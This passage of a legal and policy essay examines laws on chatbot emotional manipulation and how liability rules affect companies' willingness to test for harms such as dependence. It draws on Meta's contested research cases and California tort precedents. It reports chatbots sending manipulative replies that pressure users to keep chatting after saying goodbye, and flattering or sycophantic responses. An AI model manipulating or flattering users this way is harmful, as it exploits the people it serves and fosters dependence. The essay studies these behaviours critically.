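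New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced chatbot bills in the past two years, and Karpas reports that most focus on disclosure. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it does not change how they respond. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) includes emotional manipulation in its catalogue of chatbot designs.

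More detailed help may not be enough either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a tool that taught people about manipulative chatbot messages in advance or alerted them during the conversation. Eighty percent of participants still flagged none of the manipulative messages. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* takes another approach, recommending that lawmakers bring back chatbot legislation that targets design features rather than content.

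### Ordinary persuasion

Companies object that laws about manipulation are too vague to follow. Advertisers, charities and novelists all try to influence people's emotions, and a television series that ends each episode on a cliffhanger relies on the same curiosity as Jessie's hint. The Future of Privacy Forum, which is not hostile to the AI Act, describes parts of Article 5 as highly subjective. If a company can break the law through an effect it did not intend, it may remove harmless warmth from its chatbot to be safe.

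The guidelines partly address this by allowing lawful persuasion. An appeal to emotion is acceptable if the system is open about what it is doing, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. Personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes most cliffhangers but makes the ban less useful against a tactic that takes a little time from many people.

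A narrower rule against pressuring users to stay after they say they want to stop would be clearer. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, has a category for those that coercively stop users from leaving or pressure them to continue "against their stated wish to stop." In one example, a tired customer tells a bartender, played by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, that he wants to pay and go home and doesn't want to be persuaded to stay. The bartender closes the tab and wishes him a safe walk. A company can run tests like this before each release, and a court could understand the results. The rule would need an exception for users who may be in danger, and in the United States it would face the free speech arguments that the Character.AI litigation left unresolved.

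The wording of such a law would also matter. A ban on coercion or guilt-tripping would cover the replies that people already resent, but it would probably miss replies hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to share, which kept people chatting longest in the main experiment.

China has regulated the whole service. Its rules on humanlike AI, issued in April 2026, cover products that simulate a personality and sustain an emotional relationship, and exempt ordinary customer service and work assistants, according to Just Security. On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their main chatbots, Sixth Tone reported. ByteDance gave its users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, so the rules had not ended ByteDance's companion business, though critics of broad rules could cite the discontinued features as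 proof that companies will withdraw products people like.

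## How liability for knowledge affects safety research

The maker of a companion app can learn how its chatbot responds to goodbyes by running a few hundred short conversations, as the Harvard researchers did. Its lawyers might advise against this test, because if the company found a problem and was slow to fix it, the results could help a plaintiff win punitive damages. Without the test, the company might owe only compensation.

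Years ago Meta hired social scientists to study how its services affected people. After the two verdicts against the company in March 2026, Vanian (2026) wrote in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that such researchers' work "can become a liability." Other companies might respond by studying their users less. Whether that would save them money depends largely on how courts treat a company that chose not to study its effects on users.

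### When testing pays

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed the choice of whether to investigate a risk as an economic problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains by finding the danger early. Under negligence, its incentive depends on how courts judge ignorance. Ignorance is a defense if courts ask only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew, but not if they hold it to what it should have found out.

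Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot feature is harmful. If it is, and a court holds the company liable, the company will pay $500 million. A test that always gives the right answer costs $5 million, and a fix costs $60 million. Let q be the chance that a court will say an untested company should have known. The expected costs are:

- Test, and fix the feature if it is harmful: 5 + 0.2 × 60 = $17 million
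- Do not test: q × 0.2 × 500 = q × $100 million

Testing is cheaper only if q is above 0.17. At a q of 0.1, the company expects to pay $10 million if it stays ignorant, so it saves $7 million by not testing. If $500 million is a fair measure of the harm, its users can expect $90 million in uncompensated harm. Under strict liability q is effectively 1, so the company would test.

The threshold for q rises with the cost of the fix. If the fix costs $200 million, testing pays only when q is above 0.45, and if it costs $400 million, q must be above 0.85. For a feature that increases engagement, the cost includes the revenue lost by removing it, so a company that decides this way has the least reason to test the features that earn the most.

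The calculation so far assumes that the company fixes every problem it finds. Suppose instead that managers shelve the fix one time in ten, and that documents proving this lead to punitive damages, which double the bill to $1 billion. The expected cost of testing is then 5 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about $36 million, and the threshold for q rises to 0.36. A lawyer who doubts that managers will act on bad news therefore has a reason to discourage the test.

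### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a plaintiff can prove the feature caused the harm. That proof often requires research, and a company that does none may leave the plaintiff without evidence. The law professor Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that making plaintiffs prove causation rewards chemical manufacturers for not testing. She proposed shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers that had skipped basic safety tests. Her argument also weakens the case for relying on strict liability, because even a company that is liable without fault pays nothing if nobody can show that its product did the damage.

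In a 2004 article on environmental law, Wagner called the result an "ignorance equilibrium." She added that when the stakes are high, companies also "invest in discrediting public research" that suggests they cause harm, according to the abstract in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a company tests 100 features, 20 of which are harmful, and the test catches 90 percent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 18 harmful features and 8 harmless ones. Nearly a third of the flags are false, and each false flag leaves a worrying document that a plaintiff could find.

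Other omitted factors make testing more attractive. Outside research can raise q even if the company does nothing. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that OpenAI could have predicted its product's failures, citing in part a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues that found widespread sycophancy in commercial chatbots. For sycophancy, q is probably well above 0.17 by now. It may be lower for a harm that only the company's own records could reveal, such as a gradual loss of sleep among people who chat at night.

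A company that tests and acts on the results can also use them in its defense. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises companies to test chatbots for emotionally manipulative responses and to record the results, which it calls "a crucial defense." A decision not to test also leaves evidence. If an email says the answer would be too dangerous to have, it is hard for the company to convince a jury that its ignorance was innocent.

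### The study that Meta stopped

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Plaintiffs suing Meta allege in a court filing that it then called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison." Fast Company reported that the plaintiffs also allege Meta never published the results and "lied to Congress about what it knew."

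Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was a pilot designed to overcome expectation effects. People who think Facebook is bad for them may feel better just because they know they have quit, and researchers cannot give them a placebo version. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, Stone said the pilot failed to solve that problem, "and that is the reason this study did not continue."

Stone's explanation is a sound reason to distrust the size of the effect but a weaker reason to stop work, because researchers who find a flaw in a pilot can try to design a better study. Meta's researchers could have compared people who expected to benefit from quitting with people who did not, or measured sleep instead of mood. Merck, for example, kept running trials after the unwelcome Vioxx result. The public does not know who at Meta decided to stop or whether that person mentioned lawsuits.

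### The virtual reality researchers

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees accused the company of deleting or altering safety research, mainly on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They sent their evidence to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the FTC, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. Both said Meta had tightened control over research after 2021, when Frances Haugen, another former employee, disclosed internal findings about teenagers' mental health.

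Sattizahn surveyed headset users and found that 44 percent reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Sattizahn (2025) says in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. That would be a poor legal strategy, because a court may attribute a contractor's knowledge to the company that hired it, and because a company that arranges to avoid certain reports probably already suspects what they contain.

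Savage was the only researcher on her team who specialized in young users. She says lawyers stopped her from studying which harms children were experiencing in virtual reality, so she read public app reviews instead. A letter from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office quotes guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, her written answers to the senators, Savage (2025) recalls being told that the new rules would protect researchers if their work leaked and would "mitigate risk" to Meta.

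Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety, according to Fox News. It also said that its lawyers gave advice but did not approve studies or edit results. The two sides disagree about specific episodes as well:

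- **Deleted interview evidence.** Sattizahn says Meta ordered researchers to erase evidence that adults had asked underage children in Germany for sex acts. Meta said any such deletion would have followed privacy laws on data from children under 13. Savage replied that the researchers were interviewing the child's mother, who had consented.
- **Project Horton.** Savage proposed this study of ways to establish users' ages. Meta said it dropped the project because it was already developing parental controls and a check of birth dates. Savage answered that Meta had approved the study after releasing the parental controls, so they could not explain the change of mind.

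The 180 approvals show that Meta did not abandon safety research, but neither witness had claimed that it did. They complained that Meta removed questions and edited findings, which a count of approved studies cannot disprove. Savage also points out that Meta approved Project Horton but never carried it out. Sattizahn may have a grievance, because Meta fired him about six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy, according to Senator Chuck Grassley in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). But several colleagues support his account.

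Savage also told the senators that Meta had a reason not to count children: if it acknowledged its underage users, it would have to remove them, which would lower the user numbers it reports to shareholders. Arturo Bejar, who had also testified in New Mexico, told the Oakland jury in August 2026 that Meta took the same "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 on its social media platforms (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

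The federal law on children's data encourages this because it covers general-audience services only when they have actual knowledge that a user is a child. In the worked example's terms, q is zero under that law, and a company that considers only its own liability would never ask.

### What Meta's lawyers told researchers

The District of Columbia, which had sued Meta over teenagers' safety, obtained documents that support part of the whistleblowers' account. They were four sets of messages between Meta researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. Meta demanded them back, claiming attorney-client privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the messages and described them in the October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

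In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth was about a presentation researchers planned to give executives on harmful content teenagers had seen. Williams noted that the lawyers had used the words "remove," "block" and "limit."

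Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which courts had also used to open the tobacco lawyers' files. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, saying Meta could not recharacterize the messages by "sleight of hand" (Curley 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

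Later that month, two California courts considered the same documents and disagreed with her. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the federal ruling, and *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains its reasoning. The federal court agreed that privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But Meta had kept earlier versions of the research documents, so the court saw no destruction. It let Meta keep the lawyers' advice private but ordered the company to hand over the versions from before and after that advice.

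Judge Kuhl, who presided over the K.G.M. trial, reached a similar result. Her ruling, quoted in U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), protects a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe the research and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. Plaintiffs may tell a jury what the company studied and what it kept unpublished, but not the legal advice behind those choices.

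The two business groups argue in their brief that Williams's approach would expose ordinary legal work. Lawyers often warn employees against presenting a guess as the company's conclusion or writing "this is negligence" in their notes. If a judge could call that obscuring liability, companies would have reason to ask for less advice. This is a fair objection to the breadth of her wording, but it applies less well to the advice she described, because blocking a study prevents a finding, which correcting an overstatement does not do.

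The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the court's refusal does not mean it agreed with Williams's reasoning.

A month later, Judge Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach in the states' case in Oakland, where Meta wanted to stop Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. She viewed a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Even if a message was privileged, she said, a witness could describe the report as it stood before the lawyer changed it. She also doubted that research on headsets was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. The case settled five days later.

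Comparing drafts works well when lawyers have edited a report, but it cannot help when they stopped the study before it began, because there is no earlier version to compare. It also doesn't fully deal with information that never reaches senior executives. According to MLex (2026), the Oakland jury saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical teen safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Punitive damages in California depend on what senior people knew, so a company that keeps bad news from them may avoid those damages, unless a jury concludes that someone senior arranged for the news to be withheld.

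### Chatbot makers so far

No internal documents like those in the D.C. case appear to have emerged about a leading chatbot maker's research on sycophancy or dependence. That is weak evidence of good behavior, because the ChatGPT cases have not yet reached the stage when such documents usually become public, and employees may not feel free to speak. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company assessed in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after media reports revealed highly restrictive clauses against criticizing the company.

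There is also evidence that fear of liability has not stopped research. OpenAI published its study with MIT and its estimates of how many users were in distress, and Meta's researchers published their experiment with hearts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad evaluations and use of external testers. However, the index covers AI risks in general and contains little about tests for dependence.

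The Raines and Florida have both used OpenAI's publications against it. Publishing a worrying result makes a company less exposed to fraud claims, but more exposed to negligence claims if it does nothing further.

Most of these publications predate the March 2026 verdicts, so they cannot show how companies have responded. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may become less willing to examine harm openly, but it is too early to measure any change.

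### Duties to test and disclose

The most direct remedy is a duty to test, like the one the Fifth Circuit imposed on asbestos manufacturers in *Borel*. In the worked example, this duty raises q to nearly 1 for any danger that a reasonable test would have revealed, so a company no longer saves money by remaining ignorant of it. But courts apply the duty after the harm has occurred, so a company has to guess which tests a jury will consider reasonable. A regulator could specify some tests in advance, such as measuring how often a chatbot endorses a delusion or pleads with a user who has said goodbye.

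Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should force companies to "rigorously investigate" what they have deliberately left unknown. She builds on the "knowledge remedy" proposed by another law professor, Alexandra Lahav, which would make a defendant pay for the missing research. This remedy suits harms such as gradual dependence, where a court may find good reason for concern but too little proof to award damages.

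Mandatory disclosure alone can backfire. If a company must publish whatever it finds but may choose what to study, each study becomes riskier, so the company has more reason to do none. Disclosure works better when the law also specifies what to measure. California's companion chatbot law does this in a small way by requiring annual counts of crisis referrals. An outside auditor, like the one in Meta's settlement with the states, goes further because managers cannot choose to skip a question. But an auditor will probably miss a danger that isn't on the agreed list of things to check.

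Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a shelved finding will come out, which makes ignoring one riskier. Whistleblowers can also expose a company's refusal to test, as Savage did in testimony. But a company can respond to leaks by writing less down and sharing less internally, as Savage says Meta did in response to Haugen. Protection for employees therefore works best alongside a duty to test. Grassley has introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers in the AI industry, and in 2026 he wrote to Meta about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers.

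### Protecting the repair or hiding the finding

Some rules are meant to make research less legally risky for companies by keeping evidence from juries. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a safety measure after an injury, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to improve its product while a lawsuit was pending.

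The rule covers only changes made after the injury. In the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death in August 2025, it would cover OpenAI's October changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but not the April withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, which came before he died. Federal courts also generally distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. The rule therefore encourages a company to fix a problem by keeping the fix from the jury, but the jury may still hear what the company learned.

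California has a similar but narrower rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on a vehicle's aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence of the switch because the rule does not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just because the fix could be used as evidence against it. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines could use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence for their strict liability claim.

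A privilege for self-criticism would instead keep a company's candid reviews of its own conduct out of evidence. A federal court in Washington, D.C., recognized one for a hospital's staff reviews in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). The Ninth Circuit refused to extend the privilege to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), partly because companies have other reasons to conduct them. California courts do not recognize the privilege.

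The privilege would probably lead to more testing, but it would protect a company that shelved a finding as well as one that acted on it. In the worked example, a company that has found the harm chooses between a $60 million fix and an expected liability of q × $500 million. If the finding stays secret and q is below 0.12, ignoring the harm is cheaper than fixing it. Of the remedies, the privilege is the most likely to keep findings hidden, and the broad attorney-client privilege that Meta claimed over research would have much the same effect.

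Safe harbors can avoid this by attaching conditions. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, revised in 2000, a company that finds its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the penalty if it reports the violation, generally within 21 days, and corrects it, usually within 60. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rules. A similar rule for chatbots could remove punitive damages for a company that ran agreed tests, reported the results to a regulator and fixed what it found by a deadline. Injured users would keep their right to compensation.

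Much would depend on the quality of the agreed tests, since companies would have reason to lobby for easy ones. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had passed its safety evaluations, which did not measure sycophancy. A safe harbor should therefore cover only the dangers that the tests could have detected. A company that passes a seven-day test, like those Meta ran on its AI characters, should not be protected against a claim about dependence that took months to develop.

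## A worked example: one product test under six states of knowledge

Suppose a company with 10 million weekly users tests a new version of its chatbot, B, against the current version, A. With A, 60.0 percent of users return the following week and 0.15 percent show emotional dependence. With B, the figures are 61.2 percent and 0.21 percent. If the company gives B to everyone, it can expect 120,000 more people to return each week and 6,000 more to show emotional dependence.

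The company and the test are invented, but the 0.15 percent figure matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Dependence here means roughly what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

### Could the company have found out?

A test can reveal the rise in dependence only if enough people take part. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

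n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the versions are really the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning that it will detect a true difference of size d four times in five. For the two measures, the formula gives:

- Dependence (p = 0.0018, d = 0.0006): 2 × 0.0018 × 0.9982 × 7.84 / 0.00000036 = about 78,000 users per group
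- Return (p = 0.606, d = 0.012): 2 × 0.606 × 0.394 × 7.84 / 0.000144 = about 26,000 users per group

Dependence is hundreds of times rarer than returning, but the test for it needs only three times as many people because B raises the rate of dependence by 40 percent and the rate of return by only 2 percent, each relative to its starting level.

Two groups of 78,000 are less than 2 percent of the company's users. Meta's tests of its AI characters typically put 10 percent of traffic in each group, which here would be a million people. A company that ran its retention test on that scale would already have all the conversations it needed and would lack only a way to recognize dependence in them.

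Recognizing dependent users is the difficult part. Suppose an automated classifier catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Most of its flags will be false, and the company will need about 790,000 users per group, ten times as many as with a perfect measure, though that still fits within groups of a million. Counting sessions instead of people creates another problem, because one person's sessions resemble each other. In a small example by Zhou and colleagues, the ordinary formula gives 1,440 sessions, but the test needs almost 4,000.

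A short test may also end before dependence develops. To check for this, the company could keep 100,000 users on A for six months after the launch and compare them with 100,000 users of B. A small company with 100,000 weekly users has a better excuse, because even if it put 50,000 in each group, it could measure return but not dependence.

Testing also harms some users. Among 78,000 people using B, about 47 will be dependent who would not have been with A, and among a million, 600 will be. A company that suspects a danger should therefore run the smallest test that can reveal it, and then help the people affected.

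### Six versions of the same release

Suppose that the company releases B and a California woman becomes dependent on it, withdraws from her family and is hospitalized for depression. She sues, and so does a state whose law, like New Mexico's, allows penalties only for willful violations. A court has already decided that the chatbot is a product.

The outcomes in the table are judgments about this invented company, not predictions about any pending case. "Liable" in the two columns on her own claims means liable if she can prove causation. The last column gives the weakest point in the case against the company.

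| What the company knew and did | Strict failure to warn | Negligence | Consumer protection | Punitive damages | Main reason | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was unknowable | Not liable | Not liable | No penalty; perhaps an order once the harm is known | None | Nobody can warn of an unknowable risk | Knowledge |
| It measured nothing, though published research pointed to the risk | Uncertain | Probably liable | Order possible; penalty unlikely | Unlikely | A careful company would have run an affordable test | Causation, and whether scientists generally accepted the research |
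| It measured the risk, but the result was ambiguous | Uncertain | Probably liable if it skipped a larger test | Order possible; penalty unlikely | Unlikely | Doubt called for more testing but was not knowledge of probable harm | Causation |
| The result was clear, and it warned users and redesigned B | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably no violation | Very unlikely | It acted on what it found | Proof that the warning or redesign was inadequate |
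| The result was clear, and it released B in silence | Probably liable | Probably liable | Order and penalty likely | Likely if a senior manager read the result | It knew of the danger and hid it | Causation; for punishment, who knew |
| The result was clear, but it told the public B was safe and stopped the research | Probably liable | Probably liable | Order and a large penalty likely | Likely | It contradicted its own findings | Causation; for punishment, why the research stopped |

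The table leaves out design defect, under which the woman might recover even if nobody could have known of the risk.

#### Ignorance, excusable and otherwise

A large company releasing B in late 2026 would struggle to show that the risk was unknowable, because the test was affordable and OpenAI had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests a year earlier. The company's best argument would be that dependence appeared only after a year or more of use, with no earlier sign. Even then, it could lose that excuse after launch. The Judicial Council of California cites a medical products case in which the duty to warn lasted as long as the product was in use. If the six-month comparison shows harm, the company has to respond, even if it was not at fault when it launched B.

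If the company never measured dependence, it will have to explain why. Before its study with MIT, OpenAI had not examined its users' emotional attachment, and one researcher described the work to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness." The study linked heavy use to dependence, which gave other companies a reason to investigate too. But it did not establish the cause, so a jury might not find that the scientific community accepted that the risk existed. Negligence is the stronger claim, because it depends on what a reasonable company would have done once that link was reported.

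Punitive damages are unlikely if the company simply failed to look. The California Court of Appeal's *McNeal v. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, Inc.* (2022) concerned a man who developed mesothelioma after using Old Spice talcum powder for about 20 years. The talc supplier knew in the early 1970s that asbestos was hazardous and that a few of its samples contained it. It relied on a test that could miss small amounts, although a more sensitive one existed. In 1976 it reported 74 clean samples to the Food and Drug Administration without mentioning the earlier positive results.

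The judges thought this supported a finding of negligence but reversed $3 million in punitive damages, writing that "malice is a far cry from negligence." One judge dissented, arguing that the court should have deferred to the jury's reasonable inferences. Scientists did not connect talcum powder with mesothelioma until 1994. By the majority's reasoning, a chatbot company may know that emotional dependence is harmful without knowing that B increases it. A company would be in more danger than the talc supplier if it had written down that it was avoiding a test because it feared the answer.

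#### An ambiguous result

Suppose instead that the company counts dependent users in its retention test, with only 26,000 people in each group. It finds 39 dependent users with A and 55 with B. If the versions had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Across 10 million users, the result is compatible with anything from about 1,000 fewer dependent people to 13,000 more. A test of this size had only about a 37 percent chance of detecting the true rise at the 5 percent significance level.

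The best estimate is still an increase of about 40 percent, so recording this result as "no significant harm" and stopping there would be a mistake. A test with three times as many users would probably show whether the increase is real. If the company launches anyway, it has probably been negligent, but it hasn't necessarily acted with malice.

The California Court of Appeal's *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019) supports that distinction. Eva Echeverria used Johnson's Baby Powder for about 50 years and developed ovarian cancer. By her trial, researchers had published more than 30 studies of a possible link and still disagreed. The Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made the powder had spent years defending talc. In 1997 a consultant warned it that denying any association with cancer could make the industry look like the cigarette companies, although he thought the evidence was inconclusive.

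The court held that jurors could reasonably find the subsidiary negligent for not warning women, but it rejected punitive damages because experts had not yet accepted a causal link when the company refused to, and nothing showed that the company had information unavailable to scientists. The chatbot company is in a worse position on access to information because its test results are private, and nobody outside the company can run the larger test or debate what the first one meant.

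#### A clear result

The same test with a million users in each group would leave almost no doubt that B increases dependence. With a perfect measure, the company would expect about 1,500 dependent users with A and 2,100 with B, a gap roughly ten times the ordinary random variation. Because the company assigned users to the versions at random, it would know that B caused the rise in dependence, but not whether B caused any later illness.

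A company that fixes B would not have to give up all of the commercial gain. Even if each of the 6,000 additional dependent users also accounted for one additional return, 114,000 of the 120,000 returns would remain. Suppose a redesign lowers dependence to 0.16 percent and the company tells users about the remaining risk. The company would then have done much of what the law requires, though about 1,000 more people would still be dependent than with A. A plaintiff could argue that a warning banner does little against a flattering chatbot, as the experiments with warning labels suggest. The company's best evidence would be a new test of the redesigned version.

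Silence is much harder to defend. In *McNeal*, the Court of Appeal contrasted the talc supplier with companies that had sold products made with asbestos. One of these, John Crane, told its employees that the asbestos in certain gaskets caused cancer, but told customers only if they asked for a safety data sheet. The court in John Crane's case upheld a finding of malice. A chatbot company that circulates the dependence figures internally and tells users nothing has behaved much as John Crane did.

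Its lawyers would reply that malice requires knowledge of *probable* danger, and that B makes only six more people in every 10,000 dependent, which is a remote risk for any one user. But the company made the decision for 10 million people at once, so it was almost certain that thousands more would become dependent. Jurors would probably find it more natural to consider that total than the risk to each user. The company has a better argument about severity, because someone who shows signs of dependence may never become ill. Internal evidence that such users were ending up in the hospital, or losing jobs and relationships, would largely rebut that argument.

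#### Safety claims and stopped research

If the company also advertises B as safe and ends the research, punitive damages become likely. California courts allowed them in *Pilliod v. Monsanto Company* (2021), a suit by a couple who had used the weedkiller Roundup for decades and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Jurors heard that Monsanto had sold Roundup knowing that studies behind its federal approval were invalid. Monsanto never ran a mouse study that regulators had requested and helped design. When an outside expert, James Parry, recommended further research, a Monsanto manager wrote, "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests." Monsanto scientists also drafted parts of articles that outside experts signed.

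Monsanto pointed out that the *Echeverria* court had rejected punitive damages when scientists disagreed. The judges answered that Monsanto had tried to impede or distort the science, and that the evidence against its product was stronger than the evidence against talc. An international cancer agency had classed Roundup's active ingredient as "probably" carcinogenic and genital use of talc as only "possibly" so. Stopping research is therefore most damaging to a company when it already has good evidence of harm. A company that abandons a flawed pilot study for scientific reasons has a real defense.

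The couple's jury awarded each of them $1 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to four times their compensation, about $45 million for the wife and $25 million for the husband, and the appeal judges upheld those amounts. One appeal judge agreed that Monsanto deserved punishment but thought the ratio was too high. At the same ratio, a chatbot user awarded $2 million in compensation would receive another $8 million in punitive damages.

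### Proving that B harmed one person

In most of these versions, causation is the biggest obstacle to the woman's claim. Of the 21,000 people dependent on B, 15,000 would have been dependent on A. If she knew nothing else about herself, the chance that B made the difference would be 6,000 in 21,000, or 29 percent. She has to show that it is more than 50 percent.

When a plaintiff has only statistics, some courts require that the product more than double the risk. B multiplies it by 1.4. But in *Echeverria*, the Court of Appeal accepted that studies showing a smaller increase can help when other evidence also supports causation. Echeverria's doctor also relied on the talc in her tissue, the elimination of other causes, and two studies showing that talc users had more than three and four times the usual risk. That was enough for a jury to find causation, but the court upheld an order for a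 new trial because the experts disagreed so sharply that another jury could have found for the company.

Unlike Echeverria, a chatbot user may have a dated record of her exposure. If her messages show that she was doing well before B arrived and that the chatbot then encouraged her to drop her friends, the 29 percent figure is much less informative about her case.

The company's data could also help her. Suppose the entire rise occurred among the 100,000 people who had used the chatbot most before the test, and that 3 percent of them were dependent with A and 9 percent with B. The overall rates are still 0.15 and 0.21 percent, but B has tripled the risk for this group. If she is in this group, the chance that B made the difference is 67 percent. She would need discovery to learn this, and the company can produce the comparison only if it kept the data.

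A failure-to-warn claim adds another step, because the woman must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm. On statistics alone, even with a 67 percent chance that B caused her harm, the combined chance would reach 50 percent only if a warning would have prevented at least three in four of the cases B caused. A negligent design claim avoids that step, because she can argue that the company should have kept version A.

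### What counts as one violation

The size of the state's penalty depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. Section 57-12-11 of the New Mexico Statutes (2019) sets a maximum of $5,000 per willful violation. Because the violation must be willful, the penalty in this example applies mainly if the company kept silent about a clear test result or lied about it.

Suppose the state has 2 percent of the chatbot's users, or 200,000 people. The table shows the maximum penalty on one count under four counting methods, one of which uses the roughly 18 percent of teenage users that the jury counted in New Mexico's case against Meta.

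| One violation for each | Number in the state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Additional dependent user | 120 | $600,000 |
| Dependent user of B | 420 | $2.1 million |
| User in an 18 percent share, as in New Mexico | 36,000 | $180 million |
| User exposed to B | 200,000 | $1 billion |

The company's conduct is the same in every row, yet the largest penalty is more than 1,600 times the smallest. If B brings in 2,400 additional returning users in the state each week, a $600,000 penalty comes to $250 for each of them. The company might soon earn that much back from those users, but it could not earn back $1 billion.

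The right count depends on what the law forbids. If it forbids deceiving customers, everyone who saw a false safety claim may count, whether or not it hurt them. Counting only additional dependent users would turn the case back into an injury suit and make it nearly worthless to the state. But exposure is a crude measure of blame, since the penalty would still be $1 billion if B had made only one person in the state dependent.

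Courts can also count each communication as a violation. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about misleading materials for pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found 153,351 violations of one statute and 121,844 of another. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to nearly $344 million, which the California Court of Appeal later reduced. A chatbot company that repeated a false safety claim in every session could face far more than one violation per user.

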